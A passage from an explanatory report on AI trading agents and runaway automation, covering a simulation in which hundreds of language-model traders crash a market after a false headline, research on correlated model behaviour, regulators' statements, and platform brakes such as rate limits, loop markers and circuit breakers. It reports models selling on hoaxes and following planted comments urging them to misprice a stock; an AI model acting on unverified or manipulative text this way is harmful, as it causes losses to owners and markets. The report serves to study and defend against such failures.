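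Changing the headline or the prompt made little difference. Wang and Saxena replaced the SEC report with a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation, and also tried a prompt in which analysts and a risk manager advised the trader. For each combination of headline and prompt, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases, and Luna in at least 20.

The models also received four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 that cut the technology company Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold in response to the false AP tweet about the White House and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on these two hoaxes, almost always replying that the news needed confirmation.

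When the AP tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had probably learned about this hoax in training, which wouldn't help it recognize a new one.

### One stock for one hour

The simulated market trades a single stock for an hour, in steps of one second. The stock is always worth $100, so the researchers can measure any mispricing exactly. Each second, the price changes by

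price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random movement.

Each share traded initially moves the price by $0.0004. This impact can rise fivefold when the price has been moving a lot, which the simulation includes because buyers became scarce in similar conditions in 2010. Simulated *value traders* push the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is below $100, and selling when it is above.

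Each simulated AI agent holds 300 shares and makes a trading decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. Wang and Saxena measured this delay in TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several AI agents discuss each trade. The simulated agents buy and sell as often as the real model did in similar situations, and an agent that sells offers its whole position in one order. The researchers ran each setting 50 times with up to 800 agents, and counted a fall to at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash.

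The false headline reached about 93% of the agents. With no agents in the market, it lowered the price by only 0.1%. The market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Crash rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of DeepSeek's.

In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents decided what to do. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. With 400 agents, the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping the shares. The researchers imagined that an attacker was behind the headline, but an accident could have the same effect, such as the resurfacing of an old United Airlines article in 2008.

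### Why 200 agents were enough

Two hundred agents together hold 60,000 shares. In the same market, a program that sold twice as many shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The simulation's settings explain most of the difference. If someone sells *s* shares a second, the price settles *s*/80 dollars below $100, where the value traders buy every share sold.

| Seller | Shares sold per second | Expected fall |
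|---|---|---|
| Program selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 200 | $2.50 |
| 200 agents after the headline | 233 | $2.90 |
| 400 agents after the headline | 467 | $5.80 |

Although 200 agents have fewer shares to sell than the program, they sell slightly faster because they sell them all within one 240-second decision cycle. With 400 agents, the speed alone is enough to cause a crash.

With 200 agents, the size of the orders matters too. A 300-share order arrives all at once and lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market, or by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. If several arrive close together, the price can drop below $95 before the value traders catch up. The researchers' tests fit this explanation, since 200 agents never crashed the market when each split its sale into four orders, or when volatility didn't increase the price impact. In both tests, 400 agents still crashed it every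 time.

### Falls that the agents made deeper

The agents could also cause a crash without a headline, by reacting to a falling price. When the program sold its 120,000 shares, 200 DeepSeek agents turned the 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 32% of runs, and 300 agents did so in 94%.

A larger sale, modelled on the 2010 crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3%. With 400 Gemini agents, the fall was smaller, at 10.8%, because they bought some of the shares that others were selling. Luna agents didn't deepen the fall, because they never sold in response to the price alone.

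The same fall deepened to 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, because each round of selling arrived before the market had absorbed the previous one.

These results depend on only nine answers from the agents in each situation. Wang and Saxena estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from those answers. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the fall was between 15.8% and 18.1% in most samples. With 800 Gemini agents and the smaller sale, however, the share of runs that crashed ranged from none to all.

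### Brakes outside the model

Wang and Saxena then added three brakes that run as ordinary code, outside the language model.

- The *order freeze* stops the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price drops unusually fast. The threshold is three standard deviations, or three times the typical size of a random movement over one minute.
- The *loss limit* stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of its position, and keeps it from holding more than 300 shares.
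- The *second-source rule* stops an agent from acting on a headline until another source confirms it.

They also tested a version of the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks. The table shows the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Brake | False headline | Smaller sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No brake | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
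| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

With both the order freeze and the loss limit, the agents no longer deepened either sale, and the headline never caused a crash. The loss limit can't stop an agent that sells before losing any money, and when it was used alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed.

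The loss limit worked because it halted the agent and left its shares unsold. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells the shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale set off more sales, as in the cryptocurrency cascade of October 2025. If all 400 agents sold their combined 120,000 shares within a few seconds, the price would fall by $48, roughly the size of the collapse, even if each share sold moved the price only as much as it does in a calm market. The order freeze didn't help after the 2010-sized sale, because stop-loss orders bypassed it.

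The second-source rule had no effect on the price shocks, because the agents were reacting to the price, not to news. It also failed when a second outlet copied the false headline. If half of the 400 agents treated the copy as confirmation, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Checking who published the news wouldn't have been enough to catch the four real hoaxes either, since they came through a news agency's hacked account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

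The exchange's trading pause didn't trigger in any of 300 runs with the headline. The pause depends on how far the price is from its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. In runs with the 2010-sized sale, the pause triggered about twice per run. It reduced the fall but didn't remove the agents' effect.

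### What the order freeze costs

The order freeze sometimes stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents couldn't trade for about 24 minutes of the hour. The Gemini agents were halted more often because they bought after small price falls, and their own trades moved the price enough to trigger the freeze. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and still protected the market almost as well.

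A freeze might also trap investors in a stock that has really lost value. The researchers tested this by lowering the stock's true value by 8%. Without brakes, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the order freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Investors in this market did better when the brakes stopped panic selling, but this result depends on the price returning quickly to the stock's true value.

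### How far the results depend on the set-up

The crash after a false headline survived most changes to the simulation, but some of them raised the number of agents it took.

| Change to the simulation | Runs that crashed with 200 agents | Runs that crashed with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 92–93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
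| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Five types of investor instead of one | 4% | 100% |
| The three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Each agent decides at its own pace, every 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

The last change is probably the most realistic, because real agents don't all work at the same speed. It prevented most of the crashes with 400 agents, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Mixing the models hardly helped after the headline, since all three tend to sell on bad news. It helped more when the price fell for another reason, because Luna agents didn't join the selling.

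The five types of investor included momentum traders, who sell when prices fall. Luna agents had never worsened a fall with one standard prompt, but with the five types, 400 of them turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run. The instructions an owner gives an agent can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Wang and Saxena also checked whether using a lookup table of recorded answers had distorted their results. For the ten minutes after the headline, they had Luna make a fresh decision for each agent using the prices in the simulation. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the recorded answers.

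The basic market is shallow, like the market for a thinly traded stock. In markets two to ten times deeper, the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to depth. A market five times deeper crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. The researchers didn't test anything as deep as the market for Apple's shares.

The simulation is much simpler than a real market. It has one stock, and its value traders always know what the stock is worth and never run out of money. Many real buyers withdrew during the 2010 crash, so a real market could be more fragile. But the simulation also leaves out investors who would notice a sudden bargain and start buying. The agents all hold the same number of shares in the same company, and none was already planning to sell, so the exact thresholds of 200 or 300 agents don't apply to any particular stock.

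The experiment also doesn't show that AI agents are more dangerous than simpler programs. A few hundred programs with the rule "sell everything if the word 'investigation' appears" would have caused much the same crash after the headline.

### Do better models act more alike?

If agents made different mistakes, their trades would partly cancel out. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this happens with language models. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each answer that responded to the gap between the stock's price and its value, and measured how similar the rest of the answers were.

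If the remaining part of one agent's trades has variance *σ*² (a measure of how much it fluctuates), and the average correlation between agents is *ρ*, the average over *N* agents has variance

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second doesn't. The researchers measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of about 0.010 that adding agents could not lower. For 100 independent agents, the variance would have been 0.0002. By this measure, even a very large group of the agents averages out mistakes only about as well as two independent ones.

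Pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability acted more alike, and it made no clear difference whether the same company had made both. Using models from several companies may therefore give less protection than it seems to. But the evidence for the link with ability comes from just 21 pairs drawn from the same seven models, so it is weaker than the reported statistics suggest.

Agents that act alike can also make prices more accurate. When Ross and colleagues placed the models in a simulated market with accurate information, the price followed the stock's true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The agents all detected the same mispricing, and their trades corrected it.

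This benefit disappeared when every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the stock's stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Orders from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the result partly reflects how readily the models followed instructions.

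Other simulations have had mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors in which the spread of optimistic beliefs inflated prices. It also cites experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which AI agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is consistent with Wang and Saxena's results, because their agents had all read the same headline and reacted to it in the same way, so they didn't need to copy each other.

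### How many AI agents trade real money?

Robinhood, a US brokerage popular with small investors, lets customers connect an AI agent to an account. According to Wang and Saxena, it reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026. They point out that about 1% of that number, or 1,500 agents, would be enough to crash the market that was five times deeper.

The comparison makes a crash look more likely than the number of accounts justifies. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, so 1,500 of them hold $45 million. We can't tell from Robinhood's account total how much money the agents control, how many of them hold the same stock, or how many can sell without asking their owners.

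Professional firms seem to be more cautious. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026).

Nobody has yet measured whether AI agents herd in real markets. Economists have standard ways to measure herding from trading records, but none of the studies covered by the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applied them to live trading by AI agents or recorded how agents at different firms affected each other in a live market.

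### What regulators have said

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that institutions using the same models and data could start to act alike. In June 2026 it began consulting on good practice for using AI in finance.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, was concerned that trading programs might settle on similar strategies, or learn that volatility is profitable and cause it deliberately, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that its approach to AI was "wait-and-see", and said it was simulating herding during a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

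Breeden said in a speech that AI agents responding alike could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also asked whether markets need a way to limit or stop all trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Wang and Saxena cite the speech, less tentatively, as a warning that AI agents could trigger a market meltdown.

In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee's assessment that month also considered agents at different firms reacting to similar information.

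These statements describe what could happen, and the Bank is still gathering evidence. In June 2026 it joined Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, in a simulation of AI portfolio managers. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan to compare managers that use language models with ones that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions. The comparison could show whether language models add a new risk or mostly have the same risks as older trading programs.

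## Which brakes can a platform build in, and who should hold them?

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, an order freeze prevented most of the fall after a false headline, but it also halted some agents when nothing was wrong. Social networks, mail systems, code hosts and cloud services can build in similar brakes, with similar drawbacks. A brake helps only if it limits whatever is multiplying the mistake. For example, a speed limit won't stop a single email to 400,000 people, and a cap on recipients won't stop a program that runs up a bill without contacting anyone.

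### Marking automatic messages

Programs can avoid many loops if they recognize each other's messages and don't reply to them. Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a chat system from 1988, has two commands for sending text. People normally use PRIVMSG. NOTICE delivers text the same way, but programs must never reply to it automatically. Oikarinen and Reed explain in *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (1993) that this rule prevents loops between programs that answer whatever they receive. They expected such programs, including ones controlled by an AI, to send their replies as NOTICEs. If a person asks a bot about the weather and the bot answers with a NOTICE, no other bot responds, so the loop gain is 0.

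IRC's rule against automated replies to a NOTICE normally depends on every programmer following it, but the IRC program EPIC enforces it. According to EPIC's manual page *on_notice*, any attempt to send such a reply produces an error.

Email has a similar mark. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) proposes that automatic replies carry a header line called Auto-Submitted, and that programs not reply automatically to messages that have it. An out-of-office program should also wait several days, seven by default, before sending the same notice to the same person again. The mark works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it, while the seven-day rule needs only one program to follow it. If Anna's mailbox follows the rule, her exchange with the help desk ends after one out-of-office reply. Moore also recommends that an automatic reply go to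 a single recipient, which keeps the gain at or below 1.

AI agents that write from their owners' accounts make this harder. Unless the first agent's program adds the mark, a second agent has no signal that it shouldn't answer.

GitHub attaches its equivalent to the key a program uses. Its Actions service runs *workflows*, sets of tasks that start when something happens in a project, such as someone adding code. A workflow that tidies up new code and saves the result would keep restarting itself, because saving counts as adding code. To prevent this, GitHub gives workflows a key called GITHUB_TOKEN, and most events caused with that key don't start new workflows, according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*.

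The rule also blocks some useful work. When a program proposes a change to the code, developers usually want the project's automatic tests to run on it. GitHub therefore prepares those runs but waits for a person to approve them. A developer who finds this tedious can use a personal key instead, which removes both the approval step and the protection against loops.

### Counting how often a message has gone round

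A mail server adds a line beginning with "Received" to each message it passes on. Other servers can count these lines, or *hops*, and reject a message that has too many. IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft of the standard for sending email, calls this "effective, although rarely optimal" and recommends a limit of at least 100.

A hop limit controls how long a loop lasts but not how much it grows in that time. Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, gives the example of a user with three accounts, each of which forwards its mail to the other two. The number of messages doubles at every hop. With a limit of 50 hops, someone who writes to this user would receive 2⁵⁰ error messages, or about 1.1 quadrillion, though the servers would fail long before then. The table shows how many messages one message can lead to, including the original.

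| Loop gain | Total after 16 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 36 | 1,164 | 138,000 |
| 2 | 65,535 | 1.1 quadrillion | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Bernstein's remedy was a header line called Delivered-To, in which each forwarding program records its own address. The program refuses any message that already lists its address there. If two of the three servers do this, the sender gets only a few error messages. If only one does, the other two still forward to each other, but the total falls to a few hundred. But Bernstein thought the war on mail loops could "never be won", because a badly run server elsewhere can defeat any method.

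A hop count can miss a real loop or reject mail that is no longer looping. Cisco lists the removal of Received lines as a common cause of runaway loops, since each message then looks new. *More intelligent mail loop detection* (Youngman, 2007) describes messages that had escaped from a loop on someone else's server. Youngman's server rejected them on arrival because they still had all the Received lines added during the loop.

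AWS uses a much lower limit in Lambda, a service that runs a customer's code whenever a chosen event occurs. A typical accident is a function that writes its result to the same queue that triggers it. The event carries a counter that goes up each time the function passes the event on, and according to AWS, Lambda stops the chain after about 16 runs. This makes the accident trivial if each run triggers only one more (a gain of 1). But the counter travels with the event, so each branch of a growing loop presumably has its own count, and a function that queued two events on every run could still run about 65,000 times.

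The detector is on by default and free, and AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions in August. It can't detect loops that pass through some other services, including the DynamoDB database. It can also stop a legitimate job, such as a function that downloads a long list one page at a time and queues a request for the next page after each. That function would stop after about 16 pages unless its owner had turned the detector off. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, the email alerting the owner can take up to three and a half hours, though a counter in the customer's monitoring system changes immediately.

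### Limiting speed

A common form of rate limit is the *token bucket*. (These tokens are permissions to act, and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that AI companies charge for.) Suppose each bot has a bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains one a second until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and the platform refuses any action when the bucket is empty. A bot that attempts 100 actions a second spends its 10 saved tokens almost at once, then gets one action a second. In the first minute,

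10 + 1 × 60 = 70

actions go through instead of 6,000. Someone who uses the platform normally, with a few quick actions and then a pause, would never notice the limit. The next table applies the same bucket to earlier incidents.

| Incident | Actions taken | Actions the bucket would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | about 2,700 |
| Accounting agent | 15,000 calls in under an hour | at most about 3,600 |
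| Tay | 4,200 posts in 15 minutes | about 910 |
| ARMM | 200 messages in several hours | 200 |
| NHS test email | 1 message | 1 |

A rate limit has to suit both the agent's ordinary activity and the number of recipients each action reaches. Knight couldn't have done its ordinary business at one trade a second, so a broker would need a far higher limit, which would let more mistaken trades through. For Tay, 910 posts to 214,000 followers would still have meant almost 200 million deliveries.

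The platform also has to choose whether to queue the refused actions or reject them. If it queues them, the 5,930 left over from the first minute will take another 99 minutes to go out, even if the owner has already fixed the bot. If it rejects them, the bot may retry, and the platform has to handle those requests as well. Rejecting is usually safer, provided the error message includes how long to wait before retrying.

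Limits set too low can themselves cause an outage, as GitHub's did in February 2026.

### Limiting the audience

A rate limit that counts messages would have counted the NHS test email and the GitHub post that notified almost 400,000 developers as one message each. To limit such mistakes, a platform has to count recipients. Suppose it delivers a message to 1,000 people immediately and to another 100 each second. A message to 400,000 people would take about 67 minutes to deliver. If the sender cancelled after five minutes, 31,000 people would have received it, or less than 8%.

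The platform could instead hold every message to more than 1,000 people for ten minutes before delivering any copies. The sender could then withdraw it completely, but only if something showed them the mistake in time. A line such as "This will go to 840,000 accounts" would probably have alerted the contractor in Croydon.

A fixed cap on recipients can also end a flood of replies like the one at the NHS. If one in every 1,400 recipients replies to everyone, a message to 840,000 people has a gain of 600, meaning that it draws 600 replies on average. With a cap of 1,000 recipients, the gain is about 0.7, and a message leads to an average of two or three replies before the thread dies out.

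Some messages have to reach everyone quickly, so these brakes need exceptions. A ten-minute delay would make an earthquake or flood warning much less useful. A platform could exempt approved senders, but that would still let some errors through. USGS, which sent out the 1925 earthquake as news, would surely have been approved. Checking the content of an approved sender's messages, such as the date, is more useful than delaying them.

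### Reducing the load during a failure

Retry storms need brakes in the programs that send the requests. With *exponential backoff*, a program doubles its waiting period after each failure. It also retries at a random moment within that period, so that programs don't all return at once.

In the earlier example, a service that could handle 2,000 requests a second needed almost 15 minutes to serve 60,000 programs that all retried every 30 seconds. Suppose the programs instead spread their first retries over 1 second, and those that still fail spread their next retries over 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and 16.

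| Period | Programs still waiting at the start | Programs served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 seconds | 58,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 seconds | 54,000 | 8,000 |
| 8 seconds | 46,000 | 16,000 |
| 16 seconds | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Everyone is back within about half a minute. This is simplified, because in practice the periods would overlap and rejecting requests would use some of the service's capacity.

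Programs that use backoff still keep retrying if the service stays down. A software *circuit breaker* stops these retries. It is part of the program that makes the requests and has three states, named after those of an electrical switch.

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts how many fail. If, say, half of the last 20 fail, it opens.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses all requests immediately, without contacting the service. After 30 seconds, it becomes half-open.
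- **Half-open:** the breaker lets one request through as a test. If this succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another 30 seconds.

A program that makes 50 requests a second would send 30,000 during a ten-minute outage. With a circuit breaker that opens after 20 failed requests and then allows one test request every 30 seconds, it would send about 40.

A breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose a service keeps half of its customers' data on one machine and half on another, and one machine fails. Half of all requests fail, the breaker opens, and customers whose data are still available lose access too. Separate breakers for the two machines would avoid this, but the programmer has to know that the data are split between them.

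A platform can't force outside programs to use backoff or breakers, so it must also be able to refuse requests. AWS refused requests to end its lease overload in October 2025, but engineers also restarted machines, so nobody can separate the two effects.

### Limiting costly and permanent actions

An agent may harm only its owner, slowly and without overloading anything. Many agent programs have no limit on steps or spending, but a platform can impose a spending limit by checking the balance before every paid call. The accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute, so a $100 limit would have stopped it within about eight seconds. If someone had instead responded to a billing alarm after 20 minutes, the agent would have spent about another $17,000 by then. AWS recommends such alarms for loops its detector can't identify, but they only help if someone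 is there to respond.

Spending can exceed even a hard limit. If 100 calls at $3.30 each are already running when spending reaches the limit, the owner pays up to $330 too much. The platform can prevent this by setting aside the highest possible price of each call before starting it.

Spending limits also stop useful jobs, sometimes halfway through. A half-finished change to a database may be worse than a finished one or none at all, so the agent's program should save its state and let the owner raise the limit. *Cloudflare's new plan for AI agents* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced tools in August 2026 meant to give agents an identity and payment limits.

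*Staged release* limits the harm from a faulty update by installing it on a small share of machines first. Cloudflare now does this for changes to its settings with a system called Snapstone, which monitors the machines and automatically restores the old version if something goes wrong. Before Snapstone, each team had to build the process itself, and not all did. A data file, of a kind Snapstone can now check, caused the company's outage of 18 November 2025.

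Knight had also installed its new code in stages, over several days, but this didn't reveal the fault because the orders that triggered it arrived only afterwards. A staged release tests an update only if the update does real work at each stage. Automatic restoration also relies on the old version being safe, and Knight's old version contained Power Peg.

The usual brake on deletion is a trash folder that keeps items for, say, 30 days and that the agent isn't allowed to empty. A runaway agent could still move a whole mailbox to the trash, but the owner could restore it. The main objection is privacy, because people often want what they delete to be gone for good. X requires outside developers to remove content from their own systems within 24 hours of a deletion request, so an app couldn't keep a user's deleted posts for a month in case a bot had made a mistake. X's *Automation rules* instead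 require apps that delete posts in bulk to warn users that they can't recover them.

Asking a person to confirm each action is easy to build but often ineffective. If someone approves 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, they will see about one mistake a week among a thousand requests. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 messages with one click. Confirmation is more likely to work if the platform reserves it for large or permanent actions and asks someone other than the person who requested the action.

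### The owner, the developer or the platform?

The agent's owner is the only one who knows what the agent is supposed to do. Knight knew that a customer had ordered 1,000 shares, but an exchange that received the order 100 shares at a time did not. The booksellers knew roughly what *The Making of a Fly* was worth to them. An owner can therefore set much tighter limits than a platform could impose on everyone.

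But owners don't bear all of the harm, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs an owner $20 and on average saves the owner $5 and other people $500. An owner who thinks only about their own money won't pay for it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) similarly argues that websites pay for nearly all of the 14 problems it lists that agents cause, such as disputed purchases, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Cloudflare has an interest in this argument because it sells websites tools for controlling agents, but the point about who pays doesn't depend on its figures.

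A company that develops AI models can improve many agents at once. If a new version of a model learned to stop and ask for help after a tool had failed five times, every agent that used it would benefit without any work by its owner. Developers can also cap spending on the calls they sell. However, some runaways, such as ARMM and Power Peg, involved no AI model, and many others come from the program around the model, which may restart a model that has already stopped. A developer that only receives text may not be able to tell a test database from a live one. Developers also can't stop copies of a model they have published for anyone to run.

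A platform can count and block messages, recipients and requests without understanding the agent or trusting its owner, so it is the natural place for rate limits and fan-out caps. These would have limited Tay, the NHS email and the accidental GitHub mentions, whatever their cause. But a platform can monitor only its own part of a loop. If one agent answers an email by posting in a chat, and another answers the post by sending an email, traffic on both systems may look moderate and normal.

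It therefore makes sense for the platform to set generous limits for everyone, for owners to set tighter ones for each task, and for developers to limit the steps and spending of the agents they run. If three independent brakes each miss 10% of runaways, only one runaway in 1,000 gets past all of them. Real brakes are often less independent than they look. At Citigroup, for example, one broken price feed disabled two of the checks.

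Rule 15c3-5 makes US stockbrokers responsible for controls on orders sent through them, so they can't choose who holds the brakes. Most other platforms write their own rules.

### What X requires of bots

X puts most of the responsibility on the account holder, who is "ultimately responsible" for what an account or its apps do. X's April 2026 rules allow an automated reply only if the recipient has shown that they want one, and only one reply per interaction. Bots may not reply to posts just because they contain a certain keyword, and AI reply bots need X's written approval in advance. According to X's developer guide, bots must also have an "Automated" label, name their operator and link to an account that a person manages. Bots must stop when a user tells them to.

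Most of these are written rules that X can enforce by restricting or suspending an account after a violation, but X has built at least one into its software. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that since 23 February 2026, X's API has rejected a bot's reply unless the author of the original post mentioned the bot or quoted one of its posts. X introduced this restriction to reduce spam, but it also stops bots from replying to everything in their feeds.

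Allowing a bot to reply only when a post's author has mentioned it probably wouldn't have stopped Tay. Each of Tay's looping posts apparently began with its own handle, so the rule would have allowed Tay to reply to itself. The limit of one reply per interaction has the same gap if each new post counts as a new interaction. Two bots that mention each other in every reply would also get through. X does ban nearly identical posts, which would cover 4,200 copies of one sentence, but a written ban doesn't itself block them. To end such loops, the API would have to refuse replies to the bot's own posts and cap the number of exchanges between two automated accounts.

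X's power to approve AI reply bots also raises a conflict of interest. The company that owns X runs Grok, so X's approval of Grok wouldn't be an independent check.

### Telling agents apart

To limit a runaway agent, a platform has to know which requests come from it. Websites have often counted requests by network address, but many people's agents may share the same computers in a data center. Suppose 100,000 people use one agent service and together send a website 20 requests a second. One agent runs away and sends another 100 a second. If the website allows 50 requests a second from the service and rejects the rest at random, 58% of everyone's requests fail. Cloudflare warned in October 2025 that a block could hit honest users "who just want to order pizza".

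Web Bot Auth, a method for signing requests, solves part of the problem. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key and signs each request with a matching secret key, so a website can check who sent the request, whichever computer it came from. Cloudflare started a program for signed agents in August 2025, and ChatGPT's agent was among the first to join, according to tianpan.co's *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem* (2026). The signature identifies the service but not which of its 100,000 users has the faulty agent.

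In November 2026, Cloudflare added a "Hashed User ID", a code that stands for one user of an agent service. A website can use it to block that user's agent without blocking everyone else's. Rijo reported that Cloudflare was also forming a coalition to take agent identification to standards bodies, but hadn't named any members. The proposal mainly concerns agents that run in the cloud, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Programs like OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers, are a separate problem.

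A lasting code for each user reduces privacy, because a website can use it to connect everything that user's agent does there. *Anonymous credentials* are an alternative. In a simple version, a trusted service gives each user 60 digital permits an hour, and each request uses one. A website can check that a permit is genuine and unused, but can't tell whose it is or whether two permits came from the same person. A runaway agent would run out of permits after 60 requests. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) proposed a system of this general type to the IETF in April, in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. It is an early draft, not a standard. Because the permits are anonymous, the website can't warn the owner when an agent is out of control.

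### Blocked bots and powerful gatekeepers

Any system that rewards identified agents makes things harder for unidentified ones. A student's program that checks library opening hours, or a volunteer's tool for archiving web pages, may have no company to sign its requests. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that new and specialized agents start at a disadvantage if websites accept them only through one company's registry. It is concerned that Cloudflare checks the signatures, applies the websites' policies and collects the statistics, but it doesn't oppose signatures themselves.

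Cloudflare has considerable influence here because so many websites use its network. More than half of the traffic to those sites is now automated, according to its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Cloudflare also offers site owners tools to charge for access, and a company that earns money when agents pay to enter has a reason to make free entry difficult. Website owners still choose their own policies, which differ. Manic (2026), in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, found that three businesses had dealt with customers' agents in three different ways in October alone. But if most owners keep a default setting, the company that chose it has in effect set their policy.

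An open standard that several companies can check would reduce this dependence, and so would a right to appeal. Appeals matter because even a very accurate detector blocks many legitimate agents when it handles enough of them. If ten million agents are running and a detector wrongly blocks one in 10,000 each day, it blocks 1,000 legitimate agents a day.

Reliable identification could eventually support a shared stop signal, which would let any website halt a runaway agent everywhere. This would help with loops that cross several platforms, but one website's false alarm would also stop the agent everywhere. If 10,000 websites could each stop a popular agent service, and each made a mistake once every three years, the service would stop about nine times a day. An attacker who could fake the signal could also shut down a competitor. It would be safer to let each website block the agent only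 on its own pages and send a report to the company that runs it. That company could stop the agent everywhere after several independent reports, but it would need to respond within seconds to catch something as fast as Knight's program.

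## Do trading halts work, and when do they make things worse?

Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices move too far too quickly, much as a software circuit breaker blocks requests when they keep failing. But traders can anticipate a halt, and some may rush to sell before it starts to avoid getting stuck. That selling could deepen the fall the halt was meant to stop.

### The two main US halts

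The *market-wide circuit breaker* stops trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

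The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts how regulators and exchanges needed several attempts to arrive at these thresholds. Exchanges introduced the first ones in 1988, after the Dow lost 22.6% in a single day the previous October. They set them in points, and a 250-point fall was 12% of the Dow at the time but only 4.5% by 1996, because share prices had risen. Exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, starting at 10%. The market fell by slightly less than that in the flash crash of 2010, so they lowered the thresholds to the present levels in 2012.

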